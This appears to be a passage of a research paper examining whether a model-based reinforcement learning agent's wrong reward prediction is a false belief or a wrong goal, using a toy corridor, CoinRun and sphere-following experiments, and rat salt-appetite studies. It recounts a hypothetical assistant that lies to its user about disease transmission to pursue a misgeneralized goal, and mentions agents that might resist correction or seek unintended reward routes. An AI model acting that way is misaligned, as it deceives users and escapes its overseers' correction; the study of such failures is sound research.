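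A cleaner experiment would freeze the dynamics model and change only the reward predictor, so that researchers could count the changed choices and calculate $D$. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) does the reverse with a planner similar to PlaNet. It freezes the reward predictor to hold the planning objective fixed, and keeps training the dynamics model after deployment. In the cases it illustrates, the old dynamics model ranked a worse plan above a better one, and the retrained model reversed the order.

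Even then, the result would depend on the options the planner considers. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested models that propose action sequences along with images of the expected results. It carried out 16 candidate sequences from each of 64 starting situations. The success rate was 50.2% when choosing at random, 51.6% when choosing by a learned value estimate, and 59.4% when always choosing a successful candidate where one existed. In 51 of the 64 situations, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so no scoring method could have affected success there. A planner that takes its candidates from a policy may have the same problem, because its predictor can only help it choose among the sequences the policy proposes.

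### What a small gain leaves open

When BMPC's policy walks as well alone as with its planner, it has learned what it could from the planner and, through it, from the reward predictor. We would expect this on the teacher view, but it could also happen if the predictor were the agent's goal and the policy were a quick way of pursuing it. Someone who drives to work by habit may not think about the destination, but they still want to get there and will look for another route if the road is closed.

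The equivalent test for an artificial agent is to put it in a situation where its policy and its reward predictor favour different actions. If the predictor is the goal, the agent should tend to follow it, but if the predictor only trained the policy, the agent should follow the policy. For MuZero, the outcome probably depends on the search budget, since a short search may never reach moves to which the policy assigns low probability.

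A high value of $D$ in such situations would support the goal view, but it would not rule out that the predictor had also helped train the agent, since one predictor can both guide an agent's choices and help train it, as MuZero's does. A value near zero across many unfamiliar situations and several replacement predictors would be strong evidence that the agent's current goal, if it has one, lies in its policy or value function.

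## Whether a wrong reward prediction is a false belief or a wrong goal

In the corridor, the planner walks to the empty end because its reward predictor gives 0.8 for being there. That number could be a mistaken belief that the end brings reward, or a desire to be at the end. Philosophers separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire moves someone to change the world to match it. In an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so the list and the notes may contain the same words. If the man picks up margarine when butter is on his list, he should change what is in his basket. If the detective has written "butter" for that margarine, the detective should change the notes.

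A reward predictor seems to work like both a belief and a goal. Training changes its output to match the rewards the agent received, and a planner then changes the agent's situation to make that output high.

### Functions of parts and goals of agents

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks why researchers call reinforcement learning systems, but not image classifiers, agents. In supervised learning, a classifier receives the correct label after each picture, and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system never receives the correct answer, and its actions affect its next input, so it has to learn which actions lead to more reward later. Butlin thinks a system is an agent only if it has learned to choose its outputs for this kind of instrumental value.

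By this standard, a reward predictor is more like the classifier. After each prediction, it receives the reward it should have predicted. Once a planner uses its predictions, they affect its later inputs, because they help determine where the agent goes. But the regression loss does not measure this effect. If a prediction of 0.8 sends the agent to the empty end, the loss measures only the gap between 0.8 and 0, not the coin the agent missed.

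Butlin assigns functions to the parts of a system and goals to the system as a whole. A part's function is to do whatever caused learning to preserve it, while the goal of a reinforcement learning agent is to get more reward. Butlin discusses R-Max, a model-based algorithm that keeps one table of expected next states and another of expected rewards, and uses them to evaluate every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. R-Max counts as an agent because it chooses actions for their outcomes.

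Butlin doesn't discuss reward predictors trained by regression, but the account seems to imply that their function is to predict reward accurately. The prediction of 0.8 would then be a failure to perform that function, which is closer to a false belief than to a wrong goal. However, Butlin says this sense of "goal" only distinguishes agents from other things. It doesn't describe what an agent has in mind when it acts, or whether it acts from habit. An agent could have reward as its goal in Butlin's sense and still plan entirely around something else.

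*Discovering Agents* models a similar arrangement as two agents. A critic outputs the expected reward for each action, and an actor chooses an action. The task lasts only one step, so the critic is a reward predictor. The critic's objective is to predict the actual reward accurately, but its prediction for the chosen action is also the actor's utility.

### What happens when the reward doesn't come

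If the 0.8 is a belief, unrewarded visits to the end should lower it. Suppose the agent starts each episode in cell 5 with the coin in cell 3, and its predictor keeps learning with a step size of 0.1. At the end, the input "end here" is 2 and the reward is 0, so each visit changes the weight on the end by

$$w_{\text{end}} \leftarrow w_{\text{end}} + 0.1 \times (0 - 2w_{\text{end}}) \times 2 = 0.6\,w_{\text{end}}$$

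The predicted reward falls by the same factor, while the weight on the coin stays at 0.2.

| Unrewarded visits so far | Predicted reward at the end | Score for going left | Score for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.162 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.102 |

After three visits, the planner turns left and finds the coin. The reward of 1 then starts to raise the coin's weight as well.

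Agents like Dreamer also keep training on old recordings. Suppose that after each visit the predictor trains once more on an old step with the coin and the end together. This extra training raises both weights, so the planner needs a fourth visit before it turns left. By then the prediction for the coin alone has risen from 0.2 to 0.35, although the agent has not yet been to the coin in its new place. The prediction rises because the old rewards must have come from something, and the end has become a less likely source.

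This looks like a belief responding to evidence. If the agent simply wanted to be at the end, each arrival would satisfy that desire and give it no reason to want the end less. But Byrnes's account fits the same numbers, since he thinks the reward signal changes an agent's desires from outside. People also come to want things less when those things keep disappointing them.

The predictor also differs from a person's belief because it responds only to the rewards the agent receives. Suppose the end does bring reward, but a technician has disconnected the reward signal for the afternoon. Someone who knew this would still believe that the end was rewarding, but regression would lower the prediction.

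If engineers freeze the planner's weights before it meets the new corridor, it walks to the end in every episode, no matter how many times it receives no reward. A Dreamer-style policy changes only when it trains on new imagined rollouts, and after one or two unrewarded visits, those rollouts would still train it to move right.

### An agent that saw its own penalties

An agent can receive evidence against what it is doing and not use it. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a 3D world full of obstacles. The order is random, and the agent doesn't know it at the start. The agent gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after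 the bot left.

The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal of following the bot. By the paper's definition, behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the agent has no internal representation of one.

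The result shows that observing reward is different from learning from it. Training had finished, so the agent could respond to penalties only in ways it had already learned. The bot had always been right in training, so training did little to teach the agent what to do when following the bot brought penalties. Branwen's network for the switching bandit did learn to respond to its past rewards, because the lever that gave rewards kept changing. The guide-following agent might have learned something similar from training with a wider range of bots, which its developers suggested as a remedy.

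But the agent seems to have been model-free, with no reward predictor, so the experiment can't show how an agent treats a wrong reward prediction. A planner whose predictor kept learning would probably have come to expect penalties for following the bot. The behaviour also doesn't show whether the agent had a goal of following bots or something like a fixed assumption that bots go the right way.

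*Goal Misgeneralization* also includes an imaginary case where the fault is clearly in the goal. An assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life when she always meets her friends in restaurants. During a pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant knows that she prefers this, but it still tries to book a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. More evidence about Alice's preferences wouldn't help, because the assistant already has the correct belief. The corridor planner, by contrast, lacks information about what brings reward.

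### Giving the same agent a different predictor

Plan2Explore is an agent that learns how its surroundings work before it has a task. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) had it explore simulated control environments from camera images, without any reward. It used its dynamics model to plan routes to situations where it expected to see something new, whereas earlier methods recognised novelty only after the agent had reached it. When the researchers later added a reward predictor for a particular task, the agent adapted with little or no further practice. It outperformed earlier methods of exploring without reward and almost matched an agent that had access to rewards.

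The reward predictor therefore gave the agent a new aim, which the dynamics model didn't contain. The agent's aim during exploration had been to find novelty.

The same exploration can serve several tasks. Suppose one reward predictor gives a simulated robot high scores for running and another gives it high scores for standing still. Their scores differ for almost every state, but neither predictor is wrong. If they were contradictory beliefs about the same fact, at least one would be false. An agent could have either of two opposite goals without making a mistake, which counts in favour of calling the predictor a goal.

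One could reply that both predictors are true beliefs, each about what a different task rewards. An accountant can know the fee scales of two clients without wanting to work for either. On this reading, the agent's goal comes from the engineer's choice of which predictor to connect. Dreamer 4 fits this reading quite well, because a single predictor covers 20 tasks and a separate code selects the current one.

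Replacing a belief can also change what someone does. A traveller who gets a corrected timetable may catch a different train to the same place. So if an agent acts differently after engineers replace its reward predictor, we learn that its choices depended on the predictor, but not whether the predictor worked as a belief or a desire.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example of an error that could be called either a false belief or a wrong goal. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain Alice's past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her past choices equally well, but an assistant that learns them will book expensive night flights. The paper counts this as a wrong goal. It also counts the assistant as capable of booking well, because an engineer could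 put in the right weights. But the assistant found its weights by trying to work out what Alice wants. If a friend bought Alice the wrong present after the same kind of reasoning, we would say that the friend had a false belief about her.

### Changing what an animal needs

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to separate what an animal expects from what it wants. They train an animal to work for a food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. Then they test whether the animal still works for the food, without delivering any. The animal should stop at once if it works because it expects that particular food, but if it relies on a stored value for the action, it should continue until new experience changes that value.

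*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) reviews cases where animals adjust immediately when a reward's value changes and others where they persist in their old behavior, especially after long training. In one early experiment, rats learned their way around a maze while thirsty. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water and ignored the food. They switched only after they had eaten the food while hungry.

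Rats can also come to want something they have only ever found disgusting. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with two levers. One lever came out of the wall before a tube squirted sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and the other before a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

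After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. They behaved as before towards the sugar lever and a third lever that predicted nothing. When their sodium returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

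A stored value can't explain this change, because every experience of the salt had been bad. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned what the lever predicted, namely saltiness, as well as how unpleasant it was. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe the change with a factor $\kappa$ that stands for the body's current need. In the version for values that change sign, the motivational value of a cue is

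$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward value learned earlier. In the original state $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the learned value is −1.3 and nothing follows the salt. If a lack of sodium raises $\kappa$ to 5, the cue's value becomes $-1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31$, and the rat approaches. Multiplying by $\kappa$ instead would give −6.5 and make the lever even more repulsive. Zhang and colleagues also report that neurons in a part of the brain involved in reward, the ventral pallidum, began to respond to a salt cue as strongly as to a sugar cue before the rats had tasted salt again. As Dayan and Berridge point out, the formula describes the change in value but not how the brain works it out.

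Byrnes thinks the salt experiment shows two parts of the brain doing different jobs. A learned world model produces thoughts, such as the thought of eating something salty, and older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem rate how appealing each thought is given the body's current needs. He argues that ordinary reinforcement learning could hardly produce this result unless the planner could apply the real reward function to imagined situations. He generally rules that out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, but tastes may be an exception, because evolution could build in a rule for scoring saltiness.

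Dayan and Berridge mention that rats can revalue salt cues even after their neocortex is removed. This supports Byrnes's view that older circuits do the scoring. But it suggests that the learned half of the process doesn't always need the neocortex, where he places most of the world model.

The same animals can fail this test when they have to act to get the salt. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, salt-deprived rats had to taste salt again in their new state before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. One explanation is that planning an action relies on remembered values, which only a new taste can update. Dayan and Berridge also describe a rival explanation in which the rat's planning system represents the new value, but with uncertainty, so old habits control the rat until tasting the salt reduces that uncertainty.

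An ordinary reward predictor would fail the test in both forms. Suppose a PlaNet-style agent had the rats' training and learned to predict a reward of −3 after the salt lever. Even if it could sense its sodium level, it would have had no chance to learn that salt becomes valuable when sodium is low, because the level never varied in training. It would avoid the lever until it happened to receive salt while low on sodium.

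An agent with a built-in rule about its needs could do better. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a reinforcement learning agent a drive function, which measures how far its body is from its ideal state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10, a squirt of salt adds 3, and the reward is how much the squirt reduces the distance from the ideal. At a level of 10, the squirt moves the body 3 units away from the ideal, so the reward is −3. At a level of 4, it reduces the distance from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If the agent predicted the amount of salt and applied this rule to its prediction, it would approach the lever as soon as its sodium fell.

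That agent would believe that the lever brings salt and have a separate standard for deciding whether salt is good. A reward predictor combines the two in one number. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that some simple representations have both directions of fit. A hen's food call, for example, both signals to her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. Her account may describe a planner's reward predictor better than either "belief" or "desire" does.

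### The same weights before and after training stops

Whether a wrong prediction resembles a false belief or a wrong goal depends on how the agent uses its predictor and on whether it is still learning.

| Agent | Repeated visits without reward | A new reward predictor | A new need, before any new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet-style planner, still learning | Change its plans | Changes its next plan | Does not lead it to revalue anything |
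| The same planner, frozen | Change nothing | Changes its next plan | Does not lead it to revalue anything |
| Dreamer, still training | Change the predictor, then the policy | Changes the policy after retraining | Does not lead it to revalue anything |
| Dreamer, frozen | Change nothing | Changes nothing | Does not lead it to revalue anything |

A wrong reward prediction is better described as a false belief while the planner is still learning, because the planner acts on it only until experience corrects it. Once training stops, the planner still uses the prediction to rank plans, but new evidence no longer changes it. The prediction then works much more like a fixed preference, even though stopping training changed none of the weights. A frozen Dreamer agent doesn't use the prediction at all, so the prediction is neither a current belief nor a current goal. Any fault that still affects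 the agent's behaviour is in the policy or in the networks that supply the policy's inputs.

One objection is that a belief doesn't become a desire just because its holder can no longer revise it. Someone with severe amnesia may walk to a café that closed last year, learn that it has closed, and make the same trip the next day. We would still say that they falsely believe the café is open. But this person wants a coffee, and would go somewhere else if a companion reminded them on the way that the café had closed. The frozen planner has no separate desire for reward that could send it to the coin, and nothing it observes can change its predictions.

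Butlin's account supports the objection in a different way. Butlin argues that a reinforcement learning system remains an agent after training stops, because its past learning still explains what it does. By the same reasoning, the frozen predictor would still have the function of predicting reward, and 0.8 would still be an error. If an engineer built a second planner with hand-set weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and a ready-made dynamics model, Butlin would not count it as an agent, because it has learned nothing. Yet the two planners would make the same choice in every corridor, even though their different histories may determine whether 0.8 counts as a failed prediction. If engineers switched learning on in both, either planner would turn towards the coin after three unrewarded visits to the end.

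## What this does to claims of goal misgeneralization

The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization depend only on behaviour. They therefore treat a planner with learned weights the same as one with identical weights set by hand, since both go to the same places. The definitions apply equally well to agents that have no reward predictor.

### Definitions based on behaviour

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximise a reward function $R$. Its goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward function. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent took. Either the agent was pursuing a goal, or it was a "device", which simply follows a fixed rule:

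$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal $R$ or device $d$. If the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger number on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

Suppose the coin is in cell 3 of the corridor and the agent walks from cell 5 to the empty end in five moves. Assume that the two possible goals, the coin and the end, have equal prior probability, and that an agent moves towards its goal 90% of the time. The probability of the path is then $(0.9^5 + 0.1^5)/2$, or about 0.295. If the only possible device is a random walker, $p_{\text{dev}}$ is $0.5^5$, or 0.031, so the walk counts as goal misgeneralization. But if we also allow a device that always goes right and one that always goes left, and give all three equal weight,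 $p_{\text{dev}}$ rises to 0.344 and the walk no longer counts.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. It worked on the small grid they tried, 20 by 20. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start.

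The formulas have a variable for the agent's goal but none for its beliefs about reward. They therefore assign a different goal to an agent that heads efficiently for the wrong place, regardless of why it goes there.

*Goal Misgeneralization* adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. The corridor planner meets this condition, since changing two weights is enough. This definition is behavioural too, since it doesn't require an internal goal.

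Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which the agent acts optimally for the training objective during training and optimally for a different objective afterwards. They prove that if the same behaviour is optimal for both objectives throughout training, a training method that doesn't favour some capable agents over others may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective. Their framework separates an agent's model of its environment from its objective. But it also separates the training objective from the descriptive part of the environment, so a mistaken belief about what is rewarded has no obvious place in it.

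We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has such a belief. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical paper on attributing goals and beliefs, proves that one can always credit an agent with the belief that it will fail at its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. For example, we could always say that the corridor agent wants the coin and believes that walking to the end is the only way to get it. The paper adds that such an explanation will rarely be useful.

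### What the CoinRun agents learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. They counted it as a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end of a test level without the coin. Goal misgeneralization became rarer still when they randomised the coin's position in more than 2% of training levels.

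An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple baseline that kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, not because it was looking for the coin.

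PPO trains a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. Its values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's error was therefore much the same as that of the corridor's reward predictor.

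Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

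A researcher who treated the critic's error as the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong destination. *Reward Function Design* links goal misgeneralization to agents judging plans with a learned value function, which departs from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. That explanation fits agents that use the value function to choose actions. PPO's actor learns from the critic but doesn't use it when acting, and Dreamer's policy has a similar relationship to its reward predictor. PPO's actor and critic can therefore generalize differently, and the actor could go wrong even if the critic were right.

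### From reward functions to reward predictors

Langosco and colleagues remark in their introduction that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics and the reward function, respectively, but their formal definition doesn't depend on this. They were contrasting reinforcement learning, where the dynamics and the reward function are separate parts of the problem, with supervised learning, where it is hard to say whether a mistake reflects poor ability or a wrong objective.

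An agent's mistakes need not divide in the same way. If we accept the correspondence, a wrong reward prediction counts as a wrong goal. But someone who fails to *understand* a reward function has a false belief about it, so the remark's wording also supports describing the wrong prediction as a false belief.

Two experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* show how the correspondence can fail. In one, an agent on a grid gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then faced 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The paper describes this as a wrong goal. Yet during training the agent had received rewards for apples and never for a shield, so a reward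 predictor trained on that experience would probably be right about both. An agent can therefore misgeneralize its goal while containing an accurate reward predictor, if its policy or value function is at fault.

In the other experiment, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the agent's goal as chopping trees as fast as possible, when the intended goal was to chop them sustainably. But a planner that predicted the reward for each tree perfectly could behave identically if its dynamics model had learned about regrowth only where trees were plentiful. Going by the remark, this would be a failure of capability.

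Some agents also propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division into capabilities and goals a sensible abstraction for behaviour, but points out that judging a target involves both, because an agent has to know what it can do before it can reject a target as unreachable. Correcting the agent's false estimates should therefore reduce failures of both capabilities and goals.

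### Four accounts of the walk to the empty end

Take the planner with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 again, starting in cell 5 with the coin in cell 3. If its goal is whatever ranks its plans, it wants to be at the end more than it wants the coin. An engineer could discover this before the agent moved by testing the predictor on imagined states where the coin is not at the end. On this account, the agent should reach the end more reliably as its dynamics model improves, and a more sophisticated agent might resist correction. The remedy is to correct the predictor early, using rewards from corridors where the coin is somewhere other than the end.

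*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many such cases an agent needs. Suppose the coin is in cell 3 in 1% of training corridors and at the end in the rest. A policy of always going right earns nothing in the unusual corridors, where the best policy would earn 0.81, so its average loss over all corridors is only 0.0081. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score could leave this policy in place.

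Their alternative is to train against an adversary that selects the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This shortfall is called regret:

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. An agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 in ordinary corridors and 0.81 in unusual ones, so the adversary keeps choosing the unusual ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises worst-case regret also scores close to the best possible after any shift within the range of levels considered.

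In practice, regret-based training helped but did not always work. Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from its substitute reached about 10% in two grid worlds and about 1% in a third. The most advanced regret-based method was robust at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, when it could calculate regret exactly. When it had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a task that involved collecting keys to open chests.

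The theory also assumes that rewards in the unusual levels are reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a place to do such training, but a learned reward predictor could make it ineffective. The faulty corridor predictor scores going right from cell 5 at 0.472 and going left at 0.162, even when the coin is in cell 3. The policy's *predicted* regret there would be 0, so the adversary would have no reason to choose that corridor.

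If reward only shapes the agent, training strengthened the walk to the end, and that behaviour may outlast any correction to the predictor. Fixing it would then require changing what training strengthens, and the order of training may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some in one stage and some in two with different targets, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score per agent, which let them predict which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents had no reward predictor, so an agent can have fairly consistent preferences in new situations without one.

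Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new features. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence. A model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it, so order seems to have a fairly small effect.

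They explain these patterns by treating the value of an object as a weighted sum of its features. Leaving out a term for how easily the network picks up each feature, and setting the value that training aims for to 1, their formula for the weights after training is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ lists the target's features and $w_0$ is the starting weights. This is also how the corridor's reward predictor learns. With features of (1, 2) and starting weights of zero, the formula gives 0.2 and 0.4. The same arithmetic can describe a policy's preferences or a network's forecasts, so the way in which an error arose doesn't show which of the two it is.

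The formula also shows how the order of training could affect the predictor. Suppose it trains first in the ordinary corridor and then in an open field that contains only a coin, without revisiting the corridor data. Its weights become 1 for the coin and 0.4 for the end, so it still predicts 0.8 at the empty end. From cell 8, with the coin in cell 3, the planner would score the end at 0.648 and the coin at 0.590, and the agent would walk away from the coin. If the field had come first, the weight on the coin would already have been 1 when the agent entered the corridor. The predictor would have made no error there, so the weight on the end would have stayed at 0.

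If the planner aims at reward itself, it is looking for reward in the wrong place, and "goal misgeneralization" is the wrong name for what happened, because its goal carried over to the new corridor but its belief about how to achieve the goal did not. This account predicts that the agent will go elsewhere after unrewarded visits if it can still learn, and that it will prefer a button that delivers reward over an unrewarded coin. Better information about reward would correct where the agent goes, but it would also make the agent better at finding ways to get reward that its designers didn't intend, so they would have to protect the reward signal too.

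On the fourth account, reward is evidence about value, and the fault is the predictor's lack of uncertainty. The training rewards never showed whether the coin or the end was valuable, yet training gave the predictor a single pair of weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping all the functions that fit the data and asking a person when the functions' outputs differ. It also warns that such an agent could be too cautious or depend too heavily on its starting assumptions.

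Armstrong and colleagues had built an agent along these lines for CoinRun. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. Their algorithm compared these with images from training and produced two hypotheses, which amounted to a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two and collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at a typical image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis. After another 100,000 time steps of training on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

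This extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, which suggests the agent already had most of the skills it needed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so identifying the right reward did not make it reliable. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is difficult for other researchers to work out why.

In the corridor, averaging the hypotheses "only the coin counts" and "only the end counts" gives a prediction of 0.5 for each place. From cell 5, the planner scores the coin in cell 3 at 0.405 and the end at 0.295, so it goes left, but only because the coin is nearer. From cell 8 it would go right. To do better, it would need to ask someone which hypothesis is right.

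### Whether world knowledge generalizes further than goals

One could conclude from CoinRun that an agent's knowledge of the world generalizes further than its goals. But if a model-based agent's reward predictions are part of its knowledge of the world, a similar result in that agent would show only that one of its predictions generalized worse than another.

The training data could explain the difference. The CoinRun agents met obstacles in many arrangements across 100,000 levels, but the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and something must closely track the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Neither condition requires goals to be inherently harder to learn than dynamics. If reward had varied in the training data but movement had not, we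 might expect the dynamics model to do worse.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyGoal* that dynamics models can fail when only the goal changes. They trained world models on expert recordings of four tasks, then tested them on eight new tasks in the same environments. One model learned from recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target, then had to help an agent avoid the block. The physics was the same and the individual states and actions were familiar, but many of their combinations were rare in the recordings.

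To rule out problems with vision, Nam and colleagues also gave some models the objects' true positions. In tasks that needed precise contact, these models' prediction errors still grew, often by one to three orders of magnitude, and planning succeeded less often. The effect was far smaller in tasks that involved only free movement, and in some of these the predictions were as good as before or better. How well the models' knowledge of the dynamics generalized therefore depended on the task.

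A likely cause is that experts tend to do the same thing in the same situation. A model can then predict the next state without using the action it receives. Nam and colleagues varied the actions given to their models and found that the predictions changed less where the experts' behaviour was most predictable.

The same fault can occur in the corridor. Suppose all the recordings show an agent walking right. A dynamics model that predicts "one cell further right" for every action makes no errors in training. Now give the planner this model and the correct reward predictor, and put the coin in cell 3. The model predicts that every plan leads to the empty end, so all plans score 0. If the planner breaks ties with a policy learned from the same recordings, the agent will walk to the empty end. An observer would see the behaviour that we have been calling a wrong goal, even though the reward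 predictor is correct.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that it matters what the agent does with an error. Suppose ten places all give a reward of 0, and the predictor's errors there are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. A system that only makes forecasts is right on average. A planner goes wherever the predicted reward is highest, so it tends to choose places whose reward it overestimates, by about 0.31 on average.

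However, this is also true of errors in the dynamics. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy trained inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. Jiang's planner made this kind of mistake when it moved right 20 times to reach a state that didn't exist.

An agent with a wrong reward prediction usually gets where it intended to go and finds everything as predicted except the reward, while an agent with a wrong dynamics model typically ends up somewhere it didn't predict. The first agent has used its skill to reach a place nobody wanted it to reach, and, as Ngo and colleagues argue, a better dynamics model may only help it get there. This can be worse than incompetence, as with the agent that followed a misleading guide from one penalty to the next and would have done better by standing still.

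Reward errors are worth separating from dynamics errors, even if both are mistakes about the world, because they have different consequences and need different data to correct. But this reason applies only while the agent acts on the reward prediction, and it doesn't show that the prediction is a goal.

### What a study should report

Before calling a predictor's error a wrong goal, researchers need to show that the error controls what the agent does. They could replace the predictor, keep everything else fixed and count how many choices change in the new situations. The CoinRun critic shows why it isn't enough to find a part of the agent that overrates where the agent goes. For an agent like Dreamer, they would also have to say whether they retrained the policy after replacing the predictor.

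Researchers who claim goal misgeneralization should report how accurate the dynamics model was along the agent's route and whether the encoder registered the intended target. Otherwise, a planner that can't see the coin, or can't predict the effect of going left, might appear not to have the coin as its goal. Searching the network for a goal is unlikely to replace these checks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on an agent's internal states failed to detect how goal-directed it was. The paper argues that the environment partly defines a goal, so the agent's internals need not contain all of it.

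The study should also specify what reward the reward function gives in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. Until someone decides which was intended, a reward predictor that assigns more reward to the gem is neither right nor wrong.

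Readers also need to know how often training separated the intended goal from its substitutes, and how often an agent that ignored the goal would reach it by chance. Armstrong and colleagues report an agent that got the coin 59.13% of the time. Without the baseline of 55.50% for an agent that ignored the coin, readers might have concluded that their agent wanted the coin but often failed to get it.

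Finally, researchers should report whether the predictor was still learning and the results of the tests for false beliefs and wrong goals, including how long the error persisted despite contrary evidence. For the corridor planner, they could report the predicted and true rewards at the coin and at the end of the corridor, that the dynamics model predicted every step correctly, and that with the correct predictor the agent turned round from every starting cell between the coin and the end. They could then reasonably call the error a wrong goal if the weights were frozen, but not if the planner was still learning and soon corrected it.
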